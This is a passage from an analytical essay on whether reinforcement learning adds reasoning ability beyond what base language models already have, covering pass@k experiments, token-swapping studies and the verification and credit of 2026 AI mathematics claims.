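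The starting scores are another reason for caution. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B is a reasoning model that Wen and colleagues used to judge competition mathematics. Yet in this study, before training, it solved none of the AIME 2024 problems on its first attempt and only 16.7% in 256 attempts. Scores this low suggest that the model ran out of space or didn't present its answers in the expected form. The paper doesn't state the limit on answer length. If training taught the models to finish within the limit and box their answers, pass@256 would rise without any new reasoning. Some pass@1 scores also differ between two of the paper's tables. The final Qwen2.5-7B model's score on MATH500 is 63.9% in one and 46.1% in the other, though the pass@256 scores match.

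The same tables show that ordinary RLVR does not always narrow the range of problems a model can solve. The change in pass@256 averaged −0.5 points but ranged from −18.2 (Llama on MATH500) to +24.4 (Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025), and on that last benchmark ordinary RLVR did slightly better than the curriculum.

### Tasks with many steps

Another objection is that contest problems are too short to show what reinforcement learning adds. In the 20-step task described earlier, raising the success rate for each step from 10% to 95% raised the chance of completing the task from almost zero to about a third. The table shows how the comparison changes with task length, assuming each step succeeds or fails independently.

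| Steps in the task | Base model, one attempt | Base model, 1,024 attempts | Trained model, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | almost 100% | 95% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 64% | 86% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1% | 77% |
| 10 | 1 in 10^10 | practically 0% | 60% |
| 20 | 1 in 10^20 | practically 0% | 36% |

The training is the same in every row, but a researcher using pass@1024 would conclude that it had only made an existing ability more reliable if they tested one-step tasks, and that it had created a new ability if they tested ten-step tasks.

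Both descriptions are correct, because the model has become more reliable at the individual steps and, on the whole task, has gained an ability that no realistic number of attempts could have got from the base model. The solution was "already there" in the base model only in a sense that makes the claim empty, since Yue and colleagues point out that even random tokens would eventually spell out the right solution if k were astronomically large. Pass@k is therefore informative only for budgets that someone could actually run.

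If each step could be checked, however, the base model would need about ten tries per step, or 200 in all, to finish the 20-step task. So whether training has achieved something that search could not depends on whether the task allows intermediate checks. A programmer can often test each function separately, but a long proof in ordinary language is harder to check piece by piece.

The example can't show how often this happens in practice. Real steps differ in difficulty, and a good model notices some of its mistakes and goes back. Training would also have to begin with shorter tasks, as in the synthetic-world studies described earlier, where accuracy on long chains rose roughly in line with this multiplication. By the definition used here, success on such a task would exceed the sampling limit but not the concept limit, since the base model could already do every step.

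### Changing a few words

Scores alone don't show which of a model's choices account for its improvement. To investigate this, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, intervened while the base model wrote its answers. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and tested it before and after training on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, with 16 attempts at each. Training raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%.

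In the main intervention, the program gave both models the same unfinished answer at every step. If their most likely next tokens differed, it used the trained model's token. Otherwise, it sampled the next token from the base model. The most likely tokens differed at about 4% of positions, and using the trained model's token there raised pass@1 to 18.4%. This increase was 90.5% of the gain from training, with a 95% confidence interval from 77% to 109%.

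The base model here sampled its tokens at random from its own probabilities at the other 96% of positions, unlike in the similar experiment by Akgül and colleagues, so the result was not simply a copy of the trained model's text. A large effect is still not very surprising, because the trained model controlled every point where the two preferred different words. A more informative control experiment used the base model's own top choice at those points, after the same opening word. Accuracy reached only 14.7%, so the trained model's particular choice of token was what helped most.

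Four percent still amounts to many changes. In 38 successful answers to problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts, the researchers counted 9,099 changes, or about 240 per answer. Three-quarters were ordinary changes of wording, and many probably made no difference to the mathematics. But each borrowed token affects everything the base model writes after it. Answers with borrowed tokens averaged 6,217 tokens, close to the trained model's 6,504 and nearly twice the base model's 3,248. Much of the gain may therefore have come from making the base model work longer on each problem.

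The trained model usually began its answers with "Alright, I have this problem". Forcing the base model to start with "Alright" alone raised its accuracy to 13.2%, which recovered 35% of the gain from training. This figure is fragile, because forcing "Alright, I" gave only 11.6% and the base model's score varied between about 8.2% and 10.3% across runs. Zhang and colleagues cite other work in which opening phrases taken from a model's training data had a similar effect. If Qwen3's pretraining data included long worked solutions that began this way, the word would prompt the model to imitate them. The base model would then be a poor stand-in for a model that had learned only from ordinary human writing.

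Other habits of the trained model were harder to transfer to the base model. The trained model wrote "Wait" 5.7 times per answer, compared with 0.3 for the base model. But when a fixed rule inserted "Wait" into the base model's answers, whether or not there was a reason to check at that point, accuracy fell to 4.5%. Under another rule, all 282 answers with six or more insertions were wrong.

Zhang and colleagues then gave the models many more attempts, and did the same with the larger Qwen3-8B. The table shows the percentage of AIME problems solved.

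| Model | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@64 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, base | 10.3 | 31.0 | 43.3 | 61.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained | 19.8 | 39.4 | 51.9 | 61.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, base with borrowed tokens | 19.0 | 41.7 | 54.7 | 67.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, base | 19.8 | 38.6 | 50.2 | 68.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 28.3 | 50.1 | 57.4 | 66.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, base with borrowed tokens | 27.2 | 51.7 | 58.3 | 72.5 |

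The base models again caught up with the trained ones by 256 attempts, so the pattern Yue and colleagues found also appears in a newer model family. The hybrid did better than either model alone, although for the 4-billion-parameter pair its lead over the base model could be due to chance. Randomly choosing one of the two models for each whole answer did not bring the same benefit. A trained model's pass@k may therefore understate the useful moves it can make, because training has also made its answers less varied. The hybrid runs both models for every token, so it is useful for research but does not save compute.

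### Getting the gain without reinforcement learning

If reinforcement learning only makes a model favour answers that were already likely, the same effect should be possible without training. Power sampling is an attempt to achieve this. It draws whole answers, each with a probability proportional to the base model's probability for that answer raised to a power, usually 4.

Power sampling differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens the choice of each token separately. Suppose a model chooses between two opening steps. Step A is 60% likely and leads to ten equally likely solutions, at 6% each. Step B is 40% likely and always leads to the same solution. Raising the probabilities of the opening steps to the fourth power favours A, with about 84%. Raising the probabilities of whole solutions to the fourth power favours B, with more than 99%, because 0.4^4 is far larger than ten times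 0.06^4. Power sampling can therefore avoid a likely first step that leads only to unlikely solutions. It can't compute these probabilities for every possible answer, so it repeatedly rewrites parts of an answer and keeps or rejects each change.

Karan and Du, who proposed the method in *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025), reported results close to GRPO's on MATH500. Zhang and colleagues found much smaller gains on the same benchmark, where the method raised Qwen3-4B-Base from 71.1% to 73.5%, while reinforcement learning reached 84.4%. Across three pairs of models, it recovered 18% to 27% of the gain from reinforcement learning. On AIME it brought no consistent improvement, and the share of answers that never reached a conclusion rose from 12% to 22%. Zhang and colleagues' results are evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning merely sharpens the base model's preferences. They aren't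 conclusive, because the sampler only approximates the sharpened distribution and may do so badly for long answers.

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, made up to 5,000 copies of a pretrained model and added random noise to all the weights of each. They scored each copy on a small set of examples and answered every test question by a vote among the best 50. With the same training computation, this method mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement learning on models of up to 8 billion parameters. They concluded that a large pretrained model is surrounded by slightly different settings of its weights that do better on particular tasks. In their tests, the share of random changes that helped grew with model size.

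If blind guessing can replace reinforcement learning, most of the model's ability must already come from pretraining. But some comparisons matched a vote among 50 copies against a single answer from the reinforcement-learning model. Gan and Isola say that part of the gain came from better formatting rather than better reasoning.

In an October 2026 reply, *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues offer a simpler explanation. They reproduced the gains, then repeated the selection and voting without changing the weights. Instead, they gave each copy of the model a fixed random preference for some tokens over others. On MATH500, this raised OLMo-3-7B-Instruct from 63.3% to 81.3%, compared with 74.7% for randomly perturbed weights on the same budget. Plain majority voting, with no selection, reached 77.7%. Selecting good copies mattered more for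 weaker models.

Most of the improvement therefore came from producing varied answers and voting. The starting model's weights never changed, so it must already have been able to reach the right answers often enough to win a vote. On these benchmarks, a large score increase is weak evidence that a model has learned anything. But voting can't select a solution that appears once in a thousand attempts, so these experiments don't test the rare solutions that the sampling limit concerns. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct had also been trained further after pretraining, so its results are weak evidence of what pretraining alone provides.

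### Learning when to use a known step

*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) gives an interpretation that fits many of these findings. On this view, a base model can already check its work or go back and try another approach, and training mainly teaches it when to do so.

The failed "Wait" rules are consistent with this, since the same word could help or hurt depending on where it appeared, but they don't test it directly. Only 2.6% of the changes in the successful answers involved opening words, pauses and similar signs of reflection, so their timing may be only a small factor. Zhang and colleagues suggest a better test, which would borrow only the trained model's reflective words, at the places where it uses them, and compare the result with a rule that inserts them equally often.

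In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) traced which attention heads in small models contributed to answers to mathematics problems before and after training. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that carry information from one position in the text to another. Supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions brought in many new heads, most of which stayed active until the end of training. GRPO activated and dropped heads as the reward rose and fell, and ended with a small set. These results offer some further support for the contrast that Yue and colleagues drew between distillation and reinforcement learning.

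The evidence that these heads are responsible for the reasoning is weaker. Switching off the new heads in a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model lowered its AIME 2024 score from 30.0% to 26.6%, a difference of one problem. Switching them off in the 7-billion-parameter version raised the score from 40.0% to 53.3%. A small change in a network's wiring could still have large effects on a long task, as the 20-step example shows.

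### Small models and short runs

All of these comparisons used models with at most 32 billion parameters, and most used 8 billion or fewer, far below the size of DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek's failed early runs with small models suggest that the size of the base model may affect what reinforcement learning can add, as well as the model's initial performance.

The training runs were short too. The longest run in the table from Yue and colleagues had about 460,000 attempts, while R1-Zero had about 5.3 million. Zhang and colleagues limited answers to 8,192 tokens and Yue and colleagues mostly to 16,384, while R1-Zero could eventually write 65,536. A test that cuts answers off early can't show whether a model has learned to sustain a long argument.

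Most of the evidence comes from math problems with short answers because they are easy to grade, but they are also the easiest to guess and the best covered in pretraining data. The programming tests avoid the guessing problem but consist mostly of self-contained exercises. None of these studies compared models on tasks that take many hours and involve tools, where small gains in reliability at each step would matter most.

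Running the same test on a frontier model would be expensive. With 100 problems, 1,024 attempts at each and 100,000 tokens per attempt, the base model alone would have to generate about 10 billion tokens. Outsiders can't run the test at all when a company keeps the base model private.

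## The record on new puzzles, open mathematical problems and research

Outsiders can examine what a frontier model produces, even though they can't compare the model with its private base model. Open mathematical problems are especially useful tests, because a solution that nobody has found can't be in the training data. During 2026 the number of solutions AI companies claimed rose from a handful to hundreds.

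These claims are easier to judge if we know whether the answer was missing from the literature and whether experts found the method new. It also helps to know how much people contributed, such as by choosing the problem, giving hints or repairing the proof, and how many failed attempts went unreported outside the company. A solution found in an old journal shows only that the model is good at searching. A new solution by a known method is evidence against the performance ceiling but only weak evidence against the concept limit.

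### Puzzles made to resist memory

The ARC Prize Foundation designs its ARC-AGI puzzles so that memorised knowledge helps as little as possible. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small interactive games without instructions, so the player has to discover the goal and what each action does. People can complete all the games. The best model at launch scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored about 30% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September.

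On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness. A harness is the software that passes the game state to the model and manages its record of earlier moves. The foundation uses its standard harness for every company's model, and it treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other scores. The second harness used context-management features that OpenAI had designed. Much of the gap between the scores was therefore probably due to Astra lacking a good way to keep track of a long game in the first test, rather than being unable to work out the rules. The higher score better shows what the model can do with suitable support, but the people who designed that support deserve part of the credit.

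Even a perfect score would not refute the performance ceiling, because people can complete every game too. Keeping the test games secret prevents a model from memorising their solutions, but the type of task may still be familiar, because developers can train the model on thousands of similar games they make themselves.

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI. When it launched in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best model solved about 5%. Fourteen months later, Astra solved 97.6% of a revised set of 43. Epoch AI had corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, so the two scores are not strictly comparable. But even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a perfect solver would have scored 58%, so the corrections can't explain most of the increase. But the people who wrote the problems already knew the answers,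 and the grading covers only the final answer, so the score is weak evidence about whether Astra's methods were new.

### Answers that already existed

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, announced on X that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, objected immediately. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, a problem counts as open on his site if he doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed, and OpenAI's researchers admitted the mistake. The mathematician Terence Tao considers such literature searches the most immediate use of AI in mathematics, but the results they find have already been proved by people.

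Some systems had found smaller new results by then. In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, in which a language model proposes changes to programs and an automatic test selects the best ones, found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice takes 49, according to Kasanmascheff's *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*. DeepMind's research agent Aletheia later attempted 700 problems from Bloom's list and solved four on its own.

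A famous problem is less likely to have a published solution that everyone overlooked, because many specialists have searched for one. Unpublished work is harder to rule out. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether smooth fluid motion in three dimensions can break down and develop unlimited speeds. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, OpenAI started work after hearing rumours that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had solved a related problem. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that an academic working with an Anthropic researcher suggested that OpenAI's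 model may have drawn on his unpublished work. OpenAI denies this.

Even if the model saw none of that work, the rumour was useful because it suggested that a famous problem might be within reach. Specialists already suspected this. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), the mathematician Martin Hairer says everyone expected this to be the next Millennium problem to be solved.

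### What has been verified

Many of the 2026 results came with a proof in Lean, the formal language that AlphaProof used. Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from the axioms, but people still have to check that the formal statement matches the intended problem. The table shows how far the main claims had been verified by early December.

| Result | Made public in 2026 | Verification |
|---|---|---|
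| Counterexample to Erdős's unit distance conjecture | May | Independent mathematicians checked it |
| Ten results in geometry, group theory and other fields | August | Lean proof for each |
| Breakdown of smooth fluid motion (Navier–Stokes) | 8 September | Lean proof, but it differs from the paper |
| 372 families of results in many fields | 6 October | Lean proofs for about 42% of the main results |
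| Kakeya conjecture (on rotating a needle in little space) and a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis | 26 October | Manuscripts available for experts to examine |
| Existence of Yang–Mills theory, part of another Millennium problem | 26 October | Proof still unpublished |
| Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture (on the limits of quantum speed-ups) | Early November | Lean proof, and experts have understood and rewritten it |
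| Riemann hypothesis (on the distribution of prime numbers) | 20 November | Lean proof, certified by two outside organisations |
| VP ≠ VNP (an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem) | 23 November | Lean proofs from two companies, with outside checks of one |
| Exact growth rate of the work needed to multiply matrices | 24 November | Lean proof of a narrower version |
| Lower bound for Boolean circuits | 24 November | Informal assessments by experts, no formal review |

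The Navier–Stokes result shows how a Lean proof can leave questions open. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) describes a study in which Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his team found that the Lean proof does not match the argument in the paper. Hansen believes the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The answer is therefore probably right, but mathematicians who study the paper may not be reading the argument that Lean checked.

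OpenAI has not published the 1,147-page proof of the Yang–Mills result. A committee of five physicists is deciding what to do with it and wants to be convinced it is correct before releasing it. An unpublished proof is a much weaker basis for accepting a result than a public Lean proof.

The October release contained 722 manuscripts, and one day later OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error. It also revised fourteen others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). An independent advisory group of mathematicians had helped OpenAI decide how to release the work, a task that does not require checking every proof. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* says the group confirmed the breakthroughs, but International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*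 says it has not endorsed the findings.

The claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis has much stronger support. Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, released a Lean proof of about 17 million lines. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, which maintain Lean and its main library, certified both the statement and the proof the next day. They used several independent checkers, including two that have been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect proof. The certificate covers the classical hypothesis, but Alpöge also claims to have proved a more general version.

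Two of the November proofs concern hard limits on computation. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that Anthropic's proof of VP ≠ VNP passed three independently written checkers, but that no thorough review by mathematicians had appeared. For matrix multiplication, OpenAI claims that the work needed to multiply two n-by-n matrices must grow at least as fast as n^2.25, which matches the upper limit it published in October. The best earlier methods needed about n^2.37. *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026) points out that the Lean proof of the lower limit leaves out circuits that use division. Kasanmascheff reports that the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun claims the best exponent is 2, which contradicts OpenAI's claim if both concern the same kind of computation.

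### Familiar methods in unfamiliar places

The unit distance problem gives the clearest view of how a model solved a famous problem, because mathematicians have studied the proof in detail. Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the number could not exceed n^(1 + o(1)), where o(1) is a term that shrinks towards zero as n grows. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved this. For infinitely many values of n, there are arrangements with at least

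n^(1 + δ) pairs one unit apart, for some fixed δ > 0

The Princeton mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. For a million points, n^0.014 is only about 1.2, so the result is interesting for what happens as n grows without limit.

Experts were impressed by the result but found little new in its techniques. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that the techniques were already known but apparently had not been used on this problem before. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, said the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". An Ars Technica article, reposted by SoylentNews (2026), also says that the proof combined existing ideas from several subfields. It quotes the Fields medallist Tim Gowers, who called the solution a milestone, and Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto,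 who found the result exciting in itself.

According to Bloom, people had missed it because most of them believed Erdős and tried to prove the conjecture. Marcus's *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines* quotes Bloom crediting the model with great patience on paths that people might dismiss and a wide knowledge of techniques. Both advantages help a model recombine existing ideas. A model trained on four fields can try a proof that combines them, which a person who knows only three well will miss.

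Henry Yuen gives a similar account of one of the ten results that OpenAI published in August, a result about quantum games whose proof starts from one of his own papers. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, he writes that the proof gets past the limits of his strategy with tricks that operator theorists and functional analysts probably know "in some collective fashion", though he had not yet digested the proof. In an earlier and smaller example, the Swiss mathematician Johannes Schmitt reported that GPT-5 had solved an open problem in algebraic geometry with techniques from a different part of the field, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help*.

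### Methods that experts call new

The October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot had proposed more than twenty years earlier. It concerns systems of equations of the form

xᵢ − xⱼ = bᵢⱼ (mod p)

The conjecture is that, for large enough p, finding values that satisfy just 1% of the equations is NP-hard, even when some choice of values satisfies 99%. A fast method for an NP-hard problem would also solve a huge class of other problems thought to be intractable. If the conjecture is true, simple approximate methods for many practical problems are already about as good as any fast method can be.

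Dana Moshkovitz, a computer scientist who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, spent weeks studying the proof with Khot and other specialists. Her husband, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026), published her summary in *More podcasts, conversations, talks*. Earlier attempts used two standard ways of encoding information, the Long Code and the Hadamard Code, and got stuck on the limits of both. Moshkovitz considers the proof's innovation to be a new code, which she calls "Hadamard with a noise test". She also found other parts that may be useful elsewhere, including a probability bound that uses a trick with harmonic numbers.

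The new code is probably the best evidence so far that a model has contributed an idea new to specialists. Moshkovitz and her colleagues knew the Hadamard Code extremely well and had not found this construction. They also judged it after studying it closely and understanding it well enough to explain the idea to others in a three-hour lecture. A sceptic could still call it recombination, because the name suggests that the new code builds on an old one.

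A result on Boolean circuits may be more important still, but experts understand it less well. A Boolean circuit is a network of simple logic gates like those in a computer chip. Since the early 1970s, researchers had tried and failed to prove that a general circuit for a problem of this kind needs a number of gates that grows faster than the length of the input. OpenAI's November paper on matrix multiplication gives such a bound for checking whether a list contains duplicates. As Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* explains, a circuit for this task needs at least about

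n(log n)^a gates, for some positive constant a

OpenAI had not announced this as a result. Ryan Williams of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University noticed it while reading the paper, and New Scientist reported it on 4 December. Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026) reports that Williams called the method a completely new framework for thinking about the limits of computation, although he could not yet explain precisely how it works. Zamir said the paper was confusing and badly written, but he was sure that the circuit result was correct. A separate preprint on the bound, also not peer reviewed, appeared the same day.

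Root.cz reports that several of the late November results share a mathematical framework based on the geometry of tensors, which are arrays of numbers that generalise matrices. If experts confirm this, the models will have found a tool that works on more than one problem, which would be harder to dismiss as a lucky combination.

Experts who see recombination and those who see new ideas are mostly talking about different proofs. Experts could trace the unit distance proof back to known tools, but the specialists who studied the Unique Games proof found a construction they did not recognise. Williams's opinion of the circuit proof is more provisional, because a method can look new until somebody rewrites it in familiar terms. Poor writing makes novelty harder to judge in either direction, since it can also make a new idea look like a long calculation until somebody extracts it. James Maynard,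 a Fields medallist at Oxford, told NPR that it had been very difficult to get any human understanding from the 166-page Navier–Stokes paper.

### How much people contributed

OpenAI says most of the October results needed little human help. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they followed one fixed procedure and took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing. OpenAI made exceptions for a few results. People also edited one of these, a partial result on the Riemann hypothesis, to make it more readable. Engadget reports that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. The blogger Zvi (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, quotes an instruction telling the model that it was meant to solve the problem even if the problem was "open".

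Outsiders can't confirm this account because OpenAI has not released the model. Andrew Sutherland of MIT told Scientific American that people should treat claims of solving problems with a single agent and a single prompt as unverified until others can repeat them. His objection concerns how the model found the proofs. Lean can check whether a proof is valid, but not who had the ideas or how many hints the model received.

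Even encouragement may help a model solve open problems. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced a proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks that had been open for more than fifty years, after researchers told it not to give up. The instruction contains no mathematics, but it counteracts a habit that models may have learned from human text, in which people usually treat famous open problems as hopeless.

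Alpöge's role in the Riemann proof was much larger. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov used a tool from calculus that fails for whole numbers. By his own account, Alpöge replaced it with a series of transformations, and Claude then determined how many the proof required. He credits Claude with the crucial steps and says he is not yet an expert in all of them. The proof is therefore good evidence that a model can go further than the mathematician directing it, though it reveals little about what a model can do alone. Maynard, quoted in International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), says nobody fully understands the proof yet.

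The Aaronson–Ambainis proof came from a different kind of collaboration, in which the startup Physical Superintelligence used an internal Claude model inside its own software. Aaronson does not know how much the software contributed. For Navier–Stokes, OpenAI first had nearly 100 agents work for about 50 hours on a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. It then ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours. They exchanged 2.7 million messages and generated about 130 billion tokens, or roughly 13 million tokens per agent. People chose the problem and the order of attack, but at that scale it would have been hard for them to supply much of the detailed reasoning.

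Scientists using the same model can also reach the same result separately. Scientific American describes near-simultaneous work on unclonable encryption, which uses quantum physics to prevent anyone from copying an encrypted message. If two groups independently ask one model the same question and get similar proofs, the model's ability probably explains more of the success than either group's guidance does, although both groups may also have started from the same published work.

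People posed nearly all of these problems, and this may be their most important remaining contribution. A famous conjecture comes from long thought about which questions matter. The circuit result is a partial exception, because nobody had asked the model for it. But it appeared in the paper as a step towards something else, and Zamir and Williams were the ones who recognised its importance.

### The attempts that failed

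A valid proof remains valid no matter how many attempts came before it, whereas in statistics, testing enough hypotheses will eventually produce a false discovery. But to judge a model's ability from its successes, we also need to know how often it failed. A company can make a modest ability look extraordinary by trying thousands of problems and announcing only the easiest ten.

OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems before the October release and published 372 families of results, or about one family for every eleven problems. This is only a rough success rate, because a family may cover several problems, some proofs may be wrong, and OpenAI published only the results it considered significant. Still, a 1% success rate would have produced only about 40 solutions. Zvi cites a ranking by which the release resolved 90 of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics, so not all of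 the problems were minor.

Other tests had much lower success rates. Aletheia solved four of 700 problems, or 0.6%. On Epoch AI's set of 68 open Erdős problems, models working with a fixed budget solved two, or about 3%. The problems, budgets and models all differed, so comparing these figures with OpenAI's doesn't give a precise measure of progress.

In August, OpenAI disclosed less about its failures. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* estimates that the tokens needed to find all ten solutions would cost about $2,000 at the prices of an existing model. That figure covers the problems OpenAI solved, and the programmer Willison (2026) pointed out that the company did not say how many others it had tried. According to Zvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Noam Brown of OpenAI confirmed that the company had tried other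 major problems without success, and added that it had not spent much on each one.

Testing older models on the same problem can show whether a new model has added anything. *But Dumbo could already fly?*, an essay in The Intrinsic Perspective, criticised OpenAI's unit distance announcement for lacking such a comparison. It suggested that OpenAI had probably tried many Erdős problems until one was solved, and reported that a mathematician had got the same result from GPT-5.5 Pro, which was already on sale. In November a study in PNAS found that GPT-5.5 Pro could reproduce the result autonomously in eight attempts, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI susține că a rezolvat o problemă matematică*. Other models also reproduced one of the August results, the existence of "non-sofic" groups. In both cases, the ability had apparently existed for some time before anyone used it on the right problem.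 These later tests are easier in one way, because researchers can choose a problem they already know a model can solve.

### Research without a proof checker

Most research has no checker as reliable as Lean. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 questions from two unpublished machine learning papers. The agents did all of the engineering themselves, but the researchers who had written the papers rejected both sets of results. Repeating one case with GPT-5.6 Sol produced much the same outcome.

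Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, and authors may judge work harshly if it differs from their own. But the result fits the earlier evidence on verifiers. An agent can run a program to see whether it works, and a formal proof with an error in it won't pass the checker. Deciding whether an experiment answers the question well takes judgement that no automatic test supplies, and a badly chosen experiment can still run perfectly and produce results.

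Credit is also harder to establish. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. A research group in Copenhagen then said it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. Biologists can test whether the enzymes work as described, but to find out whether Claude had the main idea, someone would need to compare the group's findings with the full record of what Claude received and wrote.

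Mathematicians also need judgement, because Lean can't determine whether a result is interesting. The two disappointing research projects show that a model that can solve famous conjectures may still have poor judgement in a field where mistakes are harder to detect. They don't show that reasoning models can learn only from automatic checks.

### What the discoveries mean for the three barriers

Systems trained partly on human text have now solved problems that the best human specialists could not, so the performance ceiling does not limit the finished systems, at least in mathematics. People may have missed the unit distance counterexample because they neglected the problem, but some experts had devoted much of their careers to the Unique Games Conjecture. People might eventually have solved some of these problems without the models. Aaronson thinks it very likely that they would have proved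 his conjecture with a few more years.

These results don't test whether there is a limit to what models can learn from imitation alone, because leading models are also trained with reinforcement learning. The chess models that learned only from human games remain better evidence on that narrower question.

The sampling limit is harder to assess. A long proof has many steps, so small gains at each one could add up to a proof that the base model could not reach. The companies have not reported a comparison with their base models, although one would not be prohibitively expensive. If one attempt takes three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing, then 1,024 attempts at one problem would take about 3,000 hours. OpenAI could run that test on the base model for a handful of the October problems. GPT-5.5 Pro, an older product, found the solution to the unit distance problem fairly easily, but it had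 also been through reinforcement learning.

A success by the base model would be just as informative. If it found a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture once in a thousand attempts, pretraining would already have supplied everything needed for a result that specialists call new. Inventing a new method is therefore a separate achievement from solving problems that the base model can't solve with repeated sampling.

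There is now stronger evidence against the concept limit than any of the controlled experiments provided. The new code in the Unique Games proof meets the first half of the test proposed at the start, since specialists had not found it in earlier work. The second half requires specialists to use the code to prove further results of their own, and by mid-November they were still writing up the original proof in a readable form.

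Defenders of the limit can also reply that one new construction is far from a new body of concepts. People had already posed the question that the code answers and built the field it belongs to, and the code extends an encoding they had used for decades. The reply is fair for a single construction, but it would become much weaker if the circuit proof contains the new framework that Williams thinks he sees. Researchers could then use that framework to prove limits for many other problems, some of which might make sense only in terms of it.

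## What the dispute implies for forecasts of AI progress

Each version of the imitation barrier leads to a different forecast. If the performance ceiling held, models would improve quickly until they matched the best people at a task and then level off. Models have already passed that point in mathematics. A plateau near expert level is now plausible only for work where models learn mainly by imitation because nobody can check the results well, such as running a company or judging a novel.

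Under the sampling limit, progress depends on the base model. Suppose a base model solves 10% of a set of tasks on its first attempt and 40% at least once in a thousand attempts. Reinforcement learning could then raise first-attempt accuracy to about 40%, but further gains would require a better base model. A forecaster who accepts this limit should expect progress in bursts and watch growth in pretraining more closely than growth in reinforcement learning.

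If models can only use concepts people already have, their benchmark scores could keep rising and they could prove hundreds more theorems without founding a new field. Benchmarks would not reveal this limit, because people write the questions using those same concepts.

Forecasts for the next few years depend at least as much on four practical questions as on this dispute. The questions are how far developers can still scale up reasoning training, what longer answers cost, whether skill at checkable tasks carries over to other tasks, and how much models speed up the research behind their successors.

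### A scale-up that can happen only once

OpenAI released o3 four months after o1 and used about ten times as much computation for its reasoning training. At that pace, the computation used for reasoning training would grow a thousandfold a year. In *How far can reasoning models scale?* (2025), Epoch AI argued that this couldn't last, because the total computation in the largest training runs grows only about fourfold a year. Computation for reasoning training could grow faster than the total only while it was a small part of that total.

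Suppose reasoning training starts at 1% of the total and grows tenfold every four months, while the total grows fivefold a year. Reasoning training catches up after t months, where

0.01 × 10^(t/4) = 5^(t/12)

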